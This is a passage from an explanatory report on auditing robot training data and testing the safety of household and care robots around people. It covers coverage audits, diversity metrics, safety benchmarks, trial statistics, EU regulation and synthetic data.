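The balancing-robot standard is meant to fill a gap between the others. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility and ISO 13482 doesn't address industrial sites. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* says that work on the new standard began in July 2025 and should take three years, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. Digit 5 came out well before the expected publication of the standard for robots of its kind.

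A robot arm that clears a family's table falls under ISO 13482. ISO says the new edition addresses the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. However, IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed update sets no limits and offers no test methods. If so, a manufacturer could look up which hazards to consider, but not how often the arm is allowed to fail to detect a child.

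ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. China is planning mandatory standards for humanoids. On 2 December, the news agency Xinhua reported that the industry ministry was seeking comments on nine proposed standards, including ones for mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethical design (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). The ethics standard responds to the spread of humanoids into elder care and childcare. Its announced requirements include protecting private data and getting the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact, but none concerns how reliably the robot detects the people it looks after.

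## How to audit coverage

A manufacturer doesn't have to wait for a standard to find out which people its robot's training data leaves out. It can carry out a coverage audit, a documented comparison of a dataset, or of a policy's behaviour in tests, with the situations the robot will meet. An auditor would:

1. state where the robot will work and around whom;
2. list the differences between situations that matter for safety;
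3. label the training data accordingly;
4. compare the counts with how often each situation will occur and how badly it could end;
5. test the policy where the data is thin;
6. record what remains unknown.

Nobody seems to have published such an audit for a large robot dataset, so the worked example here uses invented numbers.

### Deciding what to count

Suppose a company wants to sell a robot arm on a wheeled base that clears tables and fetches things for older people living at home. For the audit, the company might specify that the robot will work in kitchens and living rooms from early morning until late evening, that most residents are over 75, that many use a walking frame or a wheelchair, and that carers and grandchildren visit. A description such as "European homes" would be too vague to audit against.

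The company also needs to know how often these people come within the arm's reach. It could lend the robot to 20 households for two weeks with the arm switched off and count who comes near it. That would give reasonable figures for common situations but very poor ones for falls, and the households that volunteer may be healthier than later customers. The audit should include everyone who will foreseeably be in the home. That includes children, even if the company declares that the robot is not for homes with children, because grandchildren would still visit.

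The list of differences should cover people, body positions, directions of approach, objects, light and near-misses. An auditor could divide each of these almost endlessly, but a category is worth adding if it changes what the robot should do or makes a person harder to detect. Walking frames meet the first condition because their users may be unable to step back, and dim light meets the second because it hides people from cameras. Hair colour probably meets neither. People who use frames and wheelchairs should review the list, since they will think of situations that an engineer would miss.

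### Counting people in the recordings

At two images per second, DROID's 350 hours come to about 2.5 million images from each camera, which is far too many to label by hand. Software can label them first, but detectors have missed children more often than adults, so its counts may be too low for some of the people the audit is meant to find. Human checkers should review a random sample of the episodes that the software marked as empty. If the software finds people in 4,000 of 100,000 episodes, and the checkers find someone in 5 of 1,000 episodes sampled from the rest, then about 480 more episodes probably contain a person.

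For each episode with a person in it, annotators would also note whether the operator slowed down, stopped, went around the person or carried on, since the policy will learn to copy that response. If the cameras measure depth, software can calculate gaps and closing speeds and flag near-misses against stated thresholds.

The table shows part of the company's audit. The severity column gives the harm from hitting someone in each situation relative to the harm from a failed task, which counts as 1. The rows overlap because a child may also reach in from behind.

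| Situation | Expected in 100,000 episodes of use | Found in 100,000 episodes of data | Density ratio | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult within reach | 20,000 | 4,000 | 5 | 10 |
| User of a walking frame or wheelchair within reach | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Anyone within reach in dim light | 5,000 | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| Child within reach | 2,000 | 0 | Infinite | 50 |
| Someone reaching in from behind the robot | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
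| Near-miss with a correction | 100 | 2 | 50 | 20 |
| Person lying on the floor | 20 | 0 | Infinite | 100 |

The density ratio alone would put children and people on the floor first. Multiplying the expected number by the severity shows how much harm would result if the robot hit the person every time, and it gives a different order. Users of frames and wheelchairs come first (500,000), then standing adults (200,000), then children (100,000) and people in dim light (100,000). People on the floor score only 2,000 because the situation is so rare. The policy could learn from 4,000 episodes with standing adults, so the company should start its tests with frame and wheelchair users, children and people in dim light.

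These priorities depend on the severities. If the company decided that rolling over someone who has fallen was 10,000 times as bad as dropping a cup, the priority for people on the floor would rise to 200,000, the same as for standing adults. The company should publish the severities along with the counts so that others can try different ones.

The counts can also hide repetition. All 100 episodes with frames and wheelchairs might show one person at one table on one afternoon.

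### What diversity scores measure

Researchers have proposed ways to detect repetition without any categories, by calculating from the recordings themselves how much the episodes differ. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Assessment for Embodied Intelligence*, call their score diversity entropy. They take the first, middle and last images of each episode and pass them through CLIP, a network that turns images into lists of numbers so that similar images get similar numbers. The three lists together form one vector *x* for the episode. A function *K* converts the distance between two vectors into a similarity, and the diversity of *n* episodes is

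$$D = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K(x_i, x_j)\right)$$

The inner part is one episode's average similarity to the whole dataset, including itself. The published scores fit a scale on which identical episodes have a similarity of 1 and very different ones 0. A dataset of identical episodes scores 0. If the episodes are all very different, each one resembles only itself, so its average similarity is 1/*n* and the dataset gets the highest possible score, ln *n*.

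Xiao and colleagues scored 21 public datasets. The table adds the highest score that each dataset could have reached with its number of episodes.

| Dataset | Episodes | Diversity entropy | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin Buds | 50 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| NYU Door Opening | 435 | 5.27 | 6.08 |
| Roboturk | 1,786 | 7.49 | 7.49 |
| Bridge | 28,935 | 9.91 | 10.27 |
| Fractal | 87,212 | 11.37 | 11.38 |

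Of the 21 scores, 18 are within 0.1 of the maximum possible for the dataset's number of episodes. For those datasets, the score is little more than the logarithm of that number, probably because *K* falls so quickly with distance that almost any two episodes count as entirely different. Xiao and colleagues take the scores as evidence that Fractal is rich and Austin Buds limited, but Austin Buds scored as high as any dataset of 50 episodes can. Fractal, which scored highest, is the public release of Google's RT-1 data and was recorded in only two scenes.

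The score is more informative when it is well below the maximum. NYU Door Opening scores lower than four datasets with fewer episodes, and its 435 episodes are only as varied as about 194 entirely different ones (e^5.27). In a separate test on a real arm, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a VLA on 50 varied demonstrations of picking up a cube and another on 50 repetitive ones. Success rose by 26 points with the varied set and 18 with the repetitive set.

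*Diversity You Can Actually Measure* uses whole episodes instead of three images. It treats an episode as a path through a space whose dimensions include image features, the robot's joint positions and its actions. A mathematical summary of the path's shape, known as its signature, gives a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of episodes. The researchers put these similarities in a grid, divide it by the number of episodes and compute its eigenvalues, which add up to 1. The diversity score is

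$$D = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

where the *λ*s are the eigenvalues. Two identical episodes give eigenvalues of 1 and 0 and a score of 0. Two entirely different ones give 0.5 and 0.5, and a score of 0.69, the logarithm of 2. If their similarity is 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 0.56, equivalent to about 1.75 different episodes.

Across several simulated tasks, sets of demonstrations with higher scores produced more successful policies, with correlations from 0.74 to 1.00. Part of this correlation is probably due to quantity, since the sets differed in size and the score rises as episodes are added. Comparisons between sets of equal size are better evidence. Choosing demonstrations for diversity usually worked better than choosing them at random, but on harder tasks it could do worse with few demonstrations. On three of four real tasks, the chosen subset also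 beat the full dataset.

This score can miss differences that matter for safety. It did not distinguish the five lighting conditions in which operators had recorded one task, apparently because the image features carried little information about overall brightness. The signature also ignores how fast the robot moves along a path, so a demonstration in which the operator slows down beside a person can look the same as one in which the operator doesn't, unless the recorded joint positions or actions differ in some other way.

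A dataset can get the highest possible score on either measure without containing any children. If 10,000 episodes come from 10,000 very different empty kitchens, their diversity entropy is ln 10,000, or 9.21, and replacing 500 of them with episodes that include a child can't raise it. Xiao and colleagues' three images could also miss a child who runs up to the table and away again, because the images are more than eight seconds apart in a 17-second episode.

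These scores are more useful within a category. If the company's 100 episodes with frames and wheelchairs are only as varied as 12 distinct episodes, it needs to record more people in more places.

### Tracing behaviour to demonstrations

If the arm fails to slow down for a wheelchair user in a test, the company will want to know which demonstrations led it to keep going. Data attribution estimates how individual training examples affect a model's behaviour. The obvious method is to remove one episode, retrain the policy and see what changes, but doing this for every episode in a dataset of 100,000 would mean training the policy 100,000 times.

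Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. As *TUCO* (2026) explains, the method works out how the trained parameters would shift if one example counted slightly more, and how that shift would alter some measure of performance, *f*. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* turns this into an estimate of the effect of removing the example:

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell$$

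Here ∇*ℓ* is the rate at which the policy's error on that example changes with each parameter, and ∇*f* is the same rate for the performance measure. *H* is the curvature of the average training error at the trained parameters, which indicates how strongly the data as a whole constrains them.

For example, suppose a policy has one parameter, how far from a hand to stop, and learns it by averaging 100 demonstrations. The operator stops 20 cm away in 99 of them and 70 cm away in the other, so the policy stops at 20.5 cm. Removing the cautious demonstration would reduce the distance by 0.5 cm. The formula gives nearly the same change, (20.5 − 70)/100 = −0.495 cm.

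Real policies are much harder to analyse. For a model with four billion parameters, *H* would have 16 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the error and that a small change in weight has a small, smooth effect. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports that rescaling the gradients makes the estimates more stable.

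Choosing *f* is also difficult. *CUPID* (2025) points out that developers train a policy to match recorded actions but judge it by whether a long series of its own actions succeeds, with no record of the right action at each step. Held-out demonstrations provide recorded actions against which to measure influence, but in Cowling's experiment they were a poor guide to success. *CUPID* uses rollouts of the policy instead, which ties the estimate more closely to success but requires running the robot.

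Redundancy can also mislead an auditor. If 50 similar episodes taught the arm to stop for a hand, removing any one of them would change very little, so each would score near zero even though the 50 together are essential. Attribution also can't score an episode that nobody recorded. It might show that the arm kept going because of 300 episodes in which operators hurried past a colleague, but it can't show that the data contains no children. It can, however, estimate the effect of adding a newly recorded episode.

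### Testing what the robot does

Counting episodes shows where a policy might fail, but finding out whether it does requires testing. Most tests measure whether the robot finished its task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also checked the robot's recorded movements against up to eight rules, testing 24 policies on two sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO and the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365. The rules cover contact force, shifting other objects, tilting or dropping a held object, joint strain, and the robot's contact with itself. A contact of more than 200 newtons, roughly the weight of 20 kg, breaks a rule, as does pushing a nearby object more than 5 mm. Each rule applies only where it makes sense, so the robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

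| Tasks | Policy | Success | Rollouts that broke no rule | Successes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | OpenVLA | 69.4% | 77.4% | 15.6% |
| LIBERO | GR00T N1.7 | 94.2% | 72.0% | 25.5% |
| LIBERO | VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.4% |
| RoboCasa-365 | GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 46.4% |
| RoboCasa-365 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 46.0% |

Fifteen policies trained with supervised or reinforcement learning each succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO rollouts but broke a rule in 18% to 28% of them. On the kitchen tasks, each of the nine policies tested broke a rule in 38% to 56% of its successful rollouts. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate of the nine but ranked sixth on safety.

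Fan and colleagues also measure how badly a rollout breaks a rule, on a scale that rises from 0 at the limit to 1 at twice the limit or more. If the limit is 200 newtons, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, one of 300 scores 0.5, and one of 500 scores 1. On the kitchen tasks, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes, but its violations were the most severe. An auditor who counted only violations, or only unsafe successes, would get a misleading picture of π0.

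In LIBERO, excess forces usually lasted a single control step, so someone watching the video could easily miss them. An audit should log forces at every step. It should also check whether the task makes a violation hard to avoid. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke a rule, so either the task requires hard contact or the rule is too strict.

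The force figures come from a simulator and may be inaccurate, especially for brief impacts. Fan and colleagues also scored videos of a cheap real arm against two kinds of rule and found violations in 4 of 26 successes. Their results are good evidence that a success rate is a poor measure of safety, but they don't show how the policies behave around people, because the scenes contain no people and the "bystanders" in the rules are objects. The company would need to add rules for distance to a person and for the force of any contact.

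Safety labels can help improve a policy as well as evaluate it. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful rollouts, each pairing a safe rollout with an unsafe one, and trained π0.5 to favour the safe ones. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the share of rollouts with no rule violations rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

### Testing a collision monitor

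If the company also uses a vision-language model to watch the robot and warn of collisions, the audit has to cover that model too. Wang and colleagues built TouchSafeBench, the source of the simulated near-miss clips described earlier, to test how well models can do this. They generated 2,940 episodes of a robot and a person moving around 49 indoor scenes, with the simulator recording every contact. From these they took 450 clips for each of two tasks. In one, the model classifies the robot as safe, touching furniture or another part of the scene, or touching the person. In the other, it predicts whether such contact is about to happen, usually within a second.

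The table shows results when the models received ordinary images from four cameras. A score of 100 means the model recognised every event and raised no false alarms. Each of the three answers has equal weight in the score.

| Who judged the clips | Current contact | Imminent contact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2 | 48.9 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 46.3 | 40.8 |
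| Human expert | 74.1 | 75.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score for imminent contact across all input types, 51.2 with coloured depth images. The models were worst at recognising contact with furniture and walls, which they identified in 21% of clips on average, compared with 39% for contact with the person. They often reported a risk to the person when the robot was about to hit something else.

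An overhead map of the scene reduced false alarms. GPT-5.5 raised false alarms in 34% of near-misses when given the map, compared with 77% when given the robot's and person's own views. But the map made all three models worse at recognising current contact, which is hard to see on a map. A company that chose its monitor only by its false alarm rate could pick one that misses real collisions.

The problem also occurs with real images. In recordings of a mobile robot among walking people, GPT-5.5 correctly judged whether the robot was currently too close in 52% of clips, about as well as guessing. It raised an alarm in 10 of 12 near-misses. The models tested predate GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

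TouchSafeBench uses only three human figures, so its results can't show whether a monitor warns less reliably for a child or a wheelchair user.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the company moves a child-sized mannequin into the arm's path 20 times, and the arm never touches it. If the true chance of a collision is *p*, the chance of 20 trials without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For *n* trials without a collision, it is

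$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a robot completes 20 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 13.9%, so a robot that hits a child in one trial out of eight could still pass. With 300 trials the limit is 1.0%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answers. Fan and colleagues ran each policy 20 times on each LIBERO task, so a policy with no violations on a task could still have a violation rate of up to 14% there.

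The limit has to be calculated separately for each group. Suppose the company runs 300 trials without a collision, 290 with adult mannequins and 10 with child-sized ones. The limit for the mixture is 1%, but for children it is 26%.

In the next table, the company has tested most of the situations from its audit. The last two columns show the upper limit applied to 100,000 episodes of use, and then that result multiplied by severity.

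| Situation | Trials | Collisions | 95% upper limit | Possible collisions | Weighted by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 200 | 2,000 |
| Frame or wheelchair user | 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 160 | 8,000 |
| Dim light | 100 | 0 | 3.0% | 150 | 3,000 |
| Child | 20 | 0 | 14% | 280 | 14,000 |
| Reaching from behind | 60 | 0 | 4.9% | 50 | 1,000 |
| Person on the floor | 0 | – | 100% | 20 | 2,000 |

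Children now have the highest figure, even though the arm never hit the child-sized mannequin, because 20 trials are too few to rule out a high collision rate. Another 280 trials without a collision would cut their figure to about 1,000. If the arm did hit the mannequin in some of those trials, the company would discover the problem in testing instead of in a family's home.

Testing every combination to this standard is impractical. Five kinds of people in six body positions, approaching from four directions, make 120 combinations. At 300 trials each and two minutes per trial, the tests would take 1,200 hours, and a new version of the policy would need testing again. The company could run fewer trials of each combination and pool the results, but pooling can hide one dangerous combination among many safe ones. Automated searches can find failures with fewer trials, but they are designed to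 look for bad cases, so the failure rate in their trials doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use.

Comparing groups takes more trials than setting a limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the arm hits children in 2% of encounters and adults in 1%, the company would need about 2,300 trials with each group. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real encounters. Running 300 trials with the same mannequin on the same track is closer to repeating one situation 300 times than to sampling 300 independent encounters.

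### Objections to auditing

Labels that describe people can be inaccurate and can compromise privacy. An annotator can't see dementia or deafness in a video, and will often guess ages wrongly. It's usually better to label what the robot has to deal with, such as "holding a walking frame" or "head below the tabletop", than to guess a diagnosis or an age. These labels are more reliable, but they can still compromise privacy, because a walking frame suggests something about a person's health. The company can publish totals and keep the labels for individual recordings private.

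Any list of categories will miss something, especially combinations. Auditors can find missing combinations of listed categories by cross-tabulating the labels. To find unlisted categories, they could watch a few hundred random hours from the pilot homes without a checklist, and later add a category for any incident that fits none of the existing ones. Neither method guarantees a complete list, and readers may mistake an untested situation for a safe one, so auditors should state which combinations nobody counted or tested, how uncertain the expected frequencies are, and which version of the policy the audit covers.

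Outsiders can't audit private data such as Generalist's, and a company that audits itself can choose categories in which it does well. A laboratory can still test the robot's behaviour without access to the training data, for example by buying the robot and running 300 trials with a child-sized mannequin. But if the arm hits the mannequin, the laboratory can't tell whether missing demonstrations were the cause. A company could let an independent auditor label a random sample of its recordings under a confidentiality agreement and publish the counts.

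### What EU law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, comes close to requiring a coverage audit for some systems. Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk AI. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. It must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and take account of the setting. A visiting grandchild is arguably not someone on whom a table-clearing robot is meant to be used, but is clearly part of the setting. Developers also have to examine the data for biases that could affect health and safety, and identify gaps that would stop them from complying, though the article gives no minimum counts.

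These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act itself, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety laws.

Under the same regulation, Article 10 will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, including robots. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the wording given in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, says the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

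The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing the older Machinery Directive, according to a paper published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. Under the Regulation, manufacturers must assess risks and meet a list of health and safety requirements. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the technical file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations, data and tests. But until the Commission's additions apply, neither law seems to require makers of home robots to show that their training data represents the people around the robots.

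The additions will cover only high-risk AI. Whether AI counts as high-risk depends partly on whether the machine needs an outside assessment before sale. A policy that clears tables could qualify as a "safety component" even though it is not a safety device, because the amended definition includes any component whose failure endangers people.

The amended AI Act also addresses the conflict between privacy and auditing. Its new Article 4a lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnic origin, when that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. An outside auditor could therefore see the totals but not the sensitive labels. It is unclear whether makers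 of high-risk machinery can use this permission, because Article 4a is not among the few articles that still apply to them directly. A company that wants to record which of its volunteers have a disability would be safer asking for their explicit consent.

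## What synthetic data can add

An audit can show that a dataset contains no children, but researchers cannot ethically fill that gap by moving a robot arm near a child. The fourth premise, that better data would reduce the remaining harm, therefore depends partly on synthetic data, which comes from a simulator, a motion planner or a generative model. Zhou and colleagues generated all of HARP-Bench's demonstrations in simulation. On a real arm, the demonstrations helped when a person shared the work but not when the person interrupted.

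### What each method gets right

Behaviour cloning needs images that resemble what the robot's cameras will capture, and actions that suit those images. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) states that synthetic data lowers costs only when the labels for actions and outcomes remain valid. Which labels remain valid depends on how developers make the data.

| Method | What is reliable | What can be wrong |
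|---|---|---|
| Simulator with a motion planner | The robot's commands, and a record of every distance and contact | The look of the scene, the physics of soft bodies, how people move |
| Editing real images | The room, the camera view and the robot's original movement | Whether that movement still suits the edited scene |
| Generating video | A plausible-looking course of events | The robot's commands and all forces, which nobody measured |

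Synthetic data can usually supply enough demonstrations. The survey describes a method that turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 across 18 tasks by varying the scenes, objects and robot arms.

Making synthetic data valid is harder. Suppose an operator carries a plate past a standing adult at full speed, 20 cm away, and a developer edits the images to turn the adult into a child. The recorded commands keep the same speed and distance, so ten thousand edits like this would make children look well covered in an audit while teaching the policy to treat them like adults. If the developer adds a wheelchair instead, the recorded path might go through its footrests.

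Generated video contains no robot commands. It can show a pan sliding off a table, but it includes no data on the pan's weight. It can still help a model recognise that something is about to go wrong, or teach it a response that doesn't depend on such physical details, such as staying still.

A simulator calculates contacts, but only approximately. *FetchMan* (2026), which trains humanoid robots in simulation, notes that handling objects requires more precise physics than driving or navigation, and that this physics is harder to simulate faithfully. Even so, it cites several projects whose policies transferred from simulation to real tabletop tasks without further training.

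### Planned motion around simulated hands

The largest test of planned data near hands is *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark with 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. Operators marked a few key poses relative to the object, such as just before the grasp and at the grasp, instead of steering the arm. Software made five variants of each pose and picked one at random for each stage, and a planner filled in a collision-free path between them. A task with four stages therefore has 5<sup>4</sup> = 625 combinations of poses without any change to the scene. The method took 1.8 minutes of human effort per task, compared with 7.4 for teleoperation.

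The team put hands in the way by combining a parametric hand model, which turns a short list of numbers into a hand's shape and pose, with a network that generates realistic grasps. This gave 462 hand-object pairs. The planner generated 500 candidate demonstrations for each of 40 tasks, and human screeners rejected under 2% of them.

Cui and colleagues then trained eight VLAs on the data and tested them on four kinds of task: grasping objects safely, working with a simulated person, avoiding clutter on a table, and avoiding a hand that holds something in mid-air. Each kind has three levels of difficulty. In the hand tasks, the hand stays still at the first level and moves at the second. At the third, it holds an unfamiliar object in a posture that never appeared in the training data. Any safety violation ends the rollout and counts as a failure. The table shows success on the hand tasks,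 and each figure is based on 150 rollouts.

| Policy | Still hand | Moving hand | New posture and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 50.7% | 54.7% | 50.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 50.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| VLA-JEPA | 44.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.3% | 50.7% | 42.7% |
| UniVLA | 18.0% | 30.0% | 19.3% |
| π0 | 3.3% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| OpenVLA | 0.0% | 20.7% | 0.0% |

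New hand postures had little effect on most of the better policies, but unfamiliar object orientations reduced success much more. In the grasping tasks, π0.5's success fell from 78.7% at the first level to 35.3% at the third, and OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 50.0% to 1.3%. A plausible explanation is that a robot can avoid an unfamiliar hand with much the same detour as a familiar one, while a rotated object needs a different grasp. Averaged over all four kinds of task, π0.5 succeeded in 69%, 67% and 57% of rollouts at the three levels, and no other policy exceeded 49% at the third.

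The result suggests that developers don't have to simulate every hand posture. However, the new postures came from the same hand model as the old ones. A real hand in an oven glove, or one bent by arthritis, could differ much more from the training data.

Seven of the eight policies did better with a moving hand than with a still one, although movement might be expected to make the task harder. The moving-hand and still-hand levels use different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable. The simulated hands also move at a constant speed, either back and forth along a line or around a circle, and may be out of the way for part of each cycle. Real hands move less predictably, because people speed up, hesitate and change their minds as they reach.

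### Avoiding the hand without finishing the task

With new hand postures, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of rollouts and collided in 10.0%. In most of the remaining 38.7%, it presumably failed without hitting anything. Cui and colleagues describe robots that stopped and never resumed, moved back and forth until time ran out, or moved the arm into a position from which it couldn't continue. Others safely picked up the wrong object. The planner, which had the exact position of everything, succeeded without a collision in 87.0% of rollouts, so most of the tasks were possible.

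Cui and colleagues call this a tension between generalisation and safety, but their results don't show a simple trade-off. Increasing the demonstrations from 50 to 500 per task raised π0.5's success rate from 48.9% to 51.3% and cut its collision rate from 12.7% to 10.0%. Both changes are small for ten times the data and could be due to chance. For OpenVLA-OFT, the same increase cut the collision rate from 20.0% to 11.7%. More varied data made the robots somewhat safer, but it didn't teach them to complete the task after a detour.

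Rearranging the objects in a tabletop task barely changed π0.5's success rate, from 58.0% to 56.3%, but more than doubled its collision rate, from 2.7% to 6.3%.

The best evidence for the fourth premise is a comparison with policies trained on demonstrations without obstacles. Of these, π0.5 collided in 60.3% of rollouts and OpenVLA-OFT in 64.0%. These figures may come from a different mix of tasks than the 2.7% and 10.0% above, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but that difference is unlikely to explain all of it. The π0.5 policy trained with obstacles took the direct route when they were removed, which suggests it hadn't just memorised detours.

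All of this happened in simulation, and the planner's published safety condition is only that the robot and the obstacle never occupy the same space. A path that clears someone's fingers by a few millimetres meets that condition, though most people would pull their hand away. In the paper's only real-robot test, an arm carrying a bowl past a fragile bottle knocked the bottle over without a safety filter and went around it with one. This is evidence that the filter helps, but it doesn't show whether practice with simulated hands makes a real arm safer around people's hands.

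### Generated videos of accidents

In *ROBOSHACKLES*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated videos of robots causing harm, whereas planned demonstrations show a robot avoiding it. They started with opening frames from real DROID recordings. One model described each scene, an image editor added a hazard, and a video generator produced what might happen next. Two of the six categories of video show direct harm, to a hand or to a whole person. In the other four, the robot creates a danger involving fire, electricity, water or a falling object.

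The training set pairs 6,000 of these clips with 6,000 ordinary DROID demonstrations. Another 1,200 generated clips, with instructions in four languages, form the test set. Reviewers discarded clips with obvious faults, such as floating objects or a gripper passing through a table. The remaining clips got near-perfect scores for plausibility, but these scores are weak evidence of the generator's quality, because the researchers had used the same criteria to select the clips.

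The main weakness of generated video is that it contains no valid robot commands to imitate. The researchers avoided this problem by giving every hazardous clip the same target action, which was not to move. They then fine-tuned WoG on these clips and on ordinary clips with their recorded actions. WoG is a policy that predicts a compact summary of the near future and uses it to choose its actions. The researchers also trained it to keep its internal representation of a hazardous scene unlike that of the accident that follows.

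The team first tested thirteen existing policies, and ten of them produced movement in every hazardous scene. Another, WoG, did so in 98.92% of the scenes. After WoG was fine-tuned, this "unsafe action rate" fell to 9.67%, or 116 of the 1,200 scenes. The rate was lowest for scenes with a hand (0.5%) and highest for scenes with falling objects (18.0%).

The improvement came with a drop in WoG's average success on one suite of ordinary simulated tasks, from 73.7% to 64.1% (the paper's supplement also gives 63.5%). Success at picking up a drink can fell from 92.7% to 74.7%, while success at opening and closing drawers rose from 50.9% to 63.0%. The paper's figures for a second suite conflict, with success falling slightly in one place and rising slightly in another.

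Part of the loss may come from a change of robot arm rather than from caution. DROID uses a different arm from those in the test suites, so fine-tuning on DROID could have made WoG worse at controlling those arms. Fine-tuning another copy of WoG on only the 6,000 ordinary demonstrations would show how much of the loss came from the hazardous clips.

### A frozen robot would score perfectly

The unsafe action rate measures only the size of predicted movements, which is much narrower than safety. Each policy receives one still image and an instruction, and predicts a series of actions. The prediction counts as safe only if each of the first six numbers describing the movement stays below 0.01 in absolute value at every step, so a policy that always predicted no movement would get a perfect score.

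A robot that pulled its gripper away from someone's hand would count as unsafe, although HABIT's operators did that to protect people. So would a robot that reached over to turn off a stove. The rates near 100% for existing policies mean that a policy trained to move nearly always moves, not that it would injure someone in almost every scene. The cutoff is also the same for all thirteen policies, although their action numbers don't all measure the same thing. If a policy outputs joint angles instead of changes in position, even an instruction to hold still could exceed 0.01.

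WoG's 64.1% success rate on ordinary tasks shows that it didn't learn to freeze everywhere. But those tasks take place in quite different scenes, so they don't measure how often it would freeze in a kitchen where a knife lies safely on the counter. Cui and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in a separate test of whether models refuse dangerous instructions. They mixed in harmless instructions so that a model that refused everything would lose points.

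It is also unclear whether WoG learned to recognise danger or traces of image editing. In the training set, every hazardous clip was generated and every safe one was real. The test clips were all generated too, so a model that froze whenever it detected traces of editing would do as well as one that recognised danger. WoG still moves in the ordinary test suites, which use simulated images, so it doesn't freeze at all artificial images, but a simulator probably leaves different traces from an image editor.

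The differences between categories suggest that WoG relies on more than editing traces, because all six would contain such traces. But some edits change more of the image than others, and the wording of an instruction may reveal an intention to harm.

To help settle this, researchers could use the same software to make harmless edits to DROID scenes, such as swapping one mug for another, and pair each scene with an ordinary instruction. Suppose WoG freezes in 90% of the hazardous edited scenes. If it also freezes in 85% of the harmless ones, it has mostly learned to detect editing, but if it freezes in only 5% of them, it has learned something about danger. Adding harmless edits to the training set would also make detecting edits a less useful shortcut. To check whether WoG misses hazards in unedited images, researchers could photograph scenes staged with a rubber knife and a mannequin's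 hand.

Even if WoG passed these tests, it would have learned only one response. Yin and colleagues plan to collect actions that resolve a hazard safely, which a robot would need when a pan is already boiling over.

### Whether simulated people resemble the missing ones

Neither dataset was designed to represent the groups most likely to be missing from robot data, such as children and wheelchair users. The metadata for each RoboShackles clip gives the hazard category and source recording but doesn't describe the person, so users can't easily count how many children appear. Developers could generate data showing these groups, but the simulated people would need realistic bodies, movements and reactions.

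Common body models are based on a narrow range of people. *Age-Inclusive 3D Human Mesh Recovery for Action-Preserving Data Anonymization* (2025) notes that SMPL, a widely used model of the human body, was trained only on scans of adults and doesn't generalise well to children or infants. *Human Mesh Modeling for Anny Body* (2025) points out that major scan collections cover adults from industrialised countries. Bodies sampled at random from SMPL-X, a successor to SMPL, average 172 cm tall, while the worldwide average at age 19 is about 171 cm for males and 159 cm for females.

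Newer tools offer a wider range. According to *SOMA* (2026), which brings several body models into one framework, the Anny model can produce bodies from infancy to old age by varying six traits, including age, weight and muscle. Anny's developers also adjusted it to match the global population better, though they say it is hard to tell how plausible its bodies are.

Copying bodies from photographs can remove some of their variation. Aiersilan, Cheng and Hahn (2026), in *Investigating Anthropometric Fidelity in SAM 3D Body*, examined a recent model that reconstructs a body from a single image. The model made people who were pregnant or had age-related muscle loss or scoliosis look closer to average in shape, even when the difference was obvious in the photograph. A developer who used it to simulate care-home residents could end up with a group of fairly average adults.

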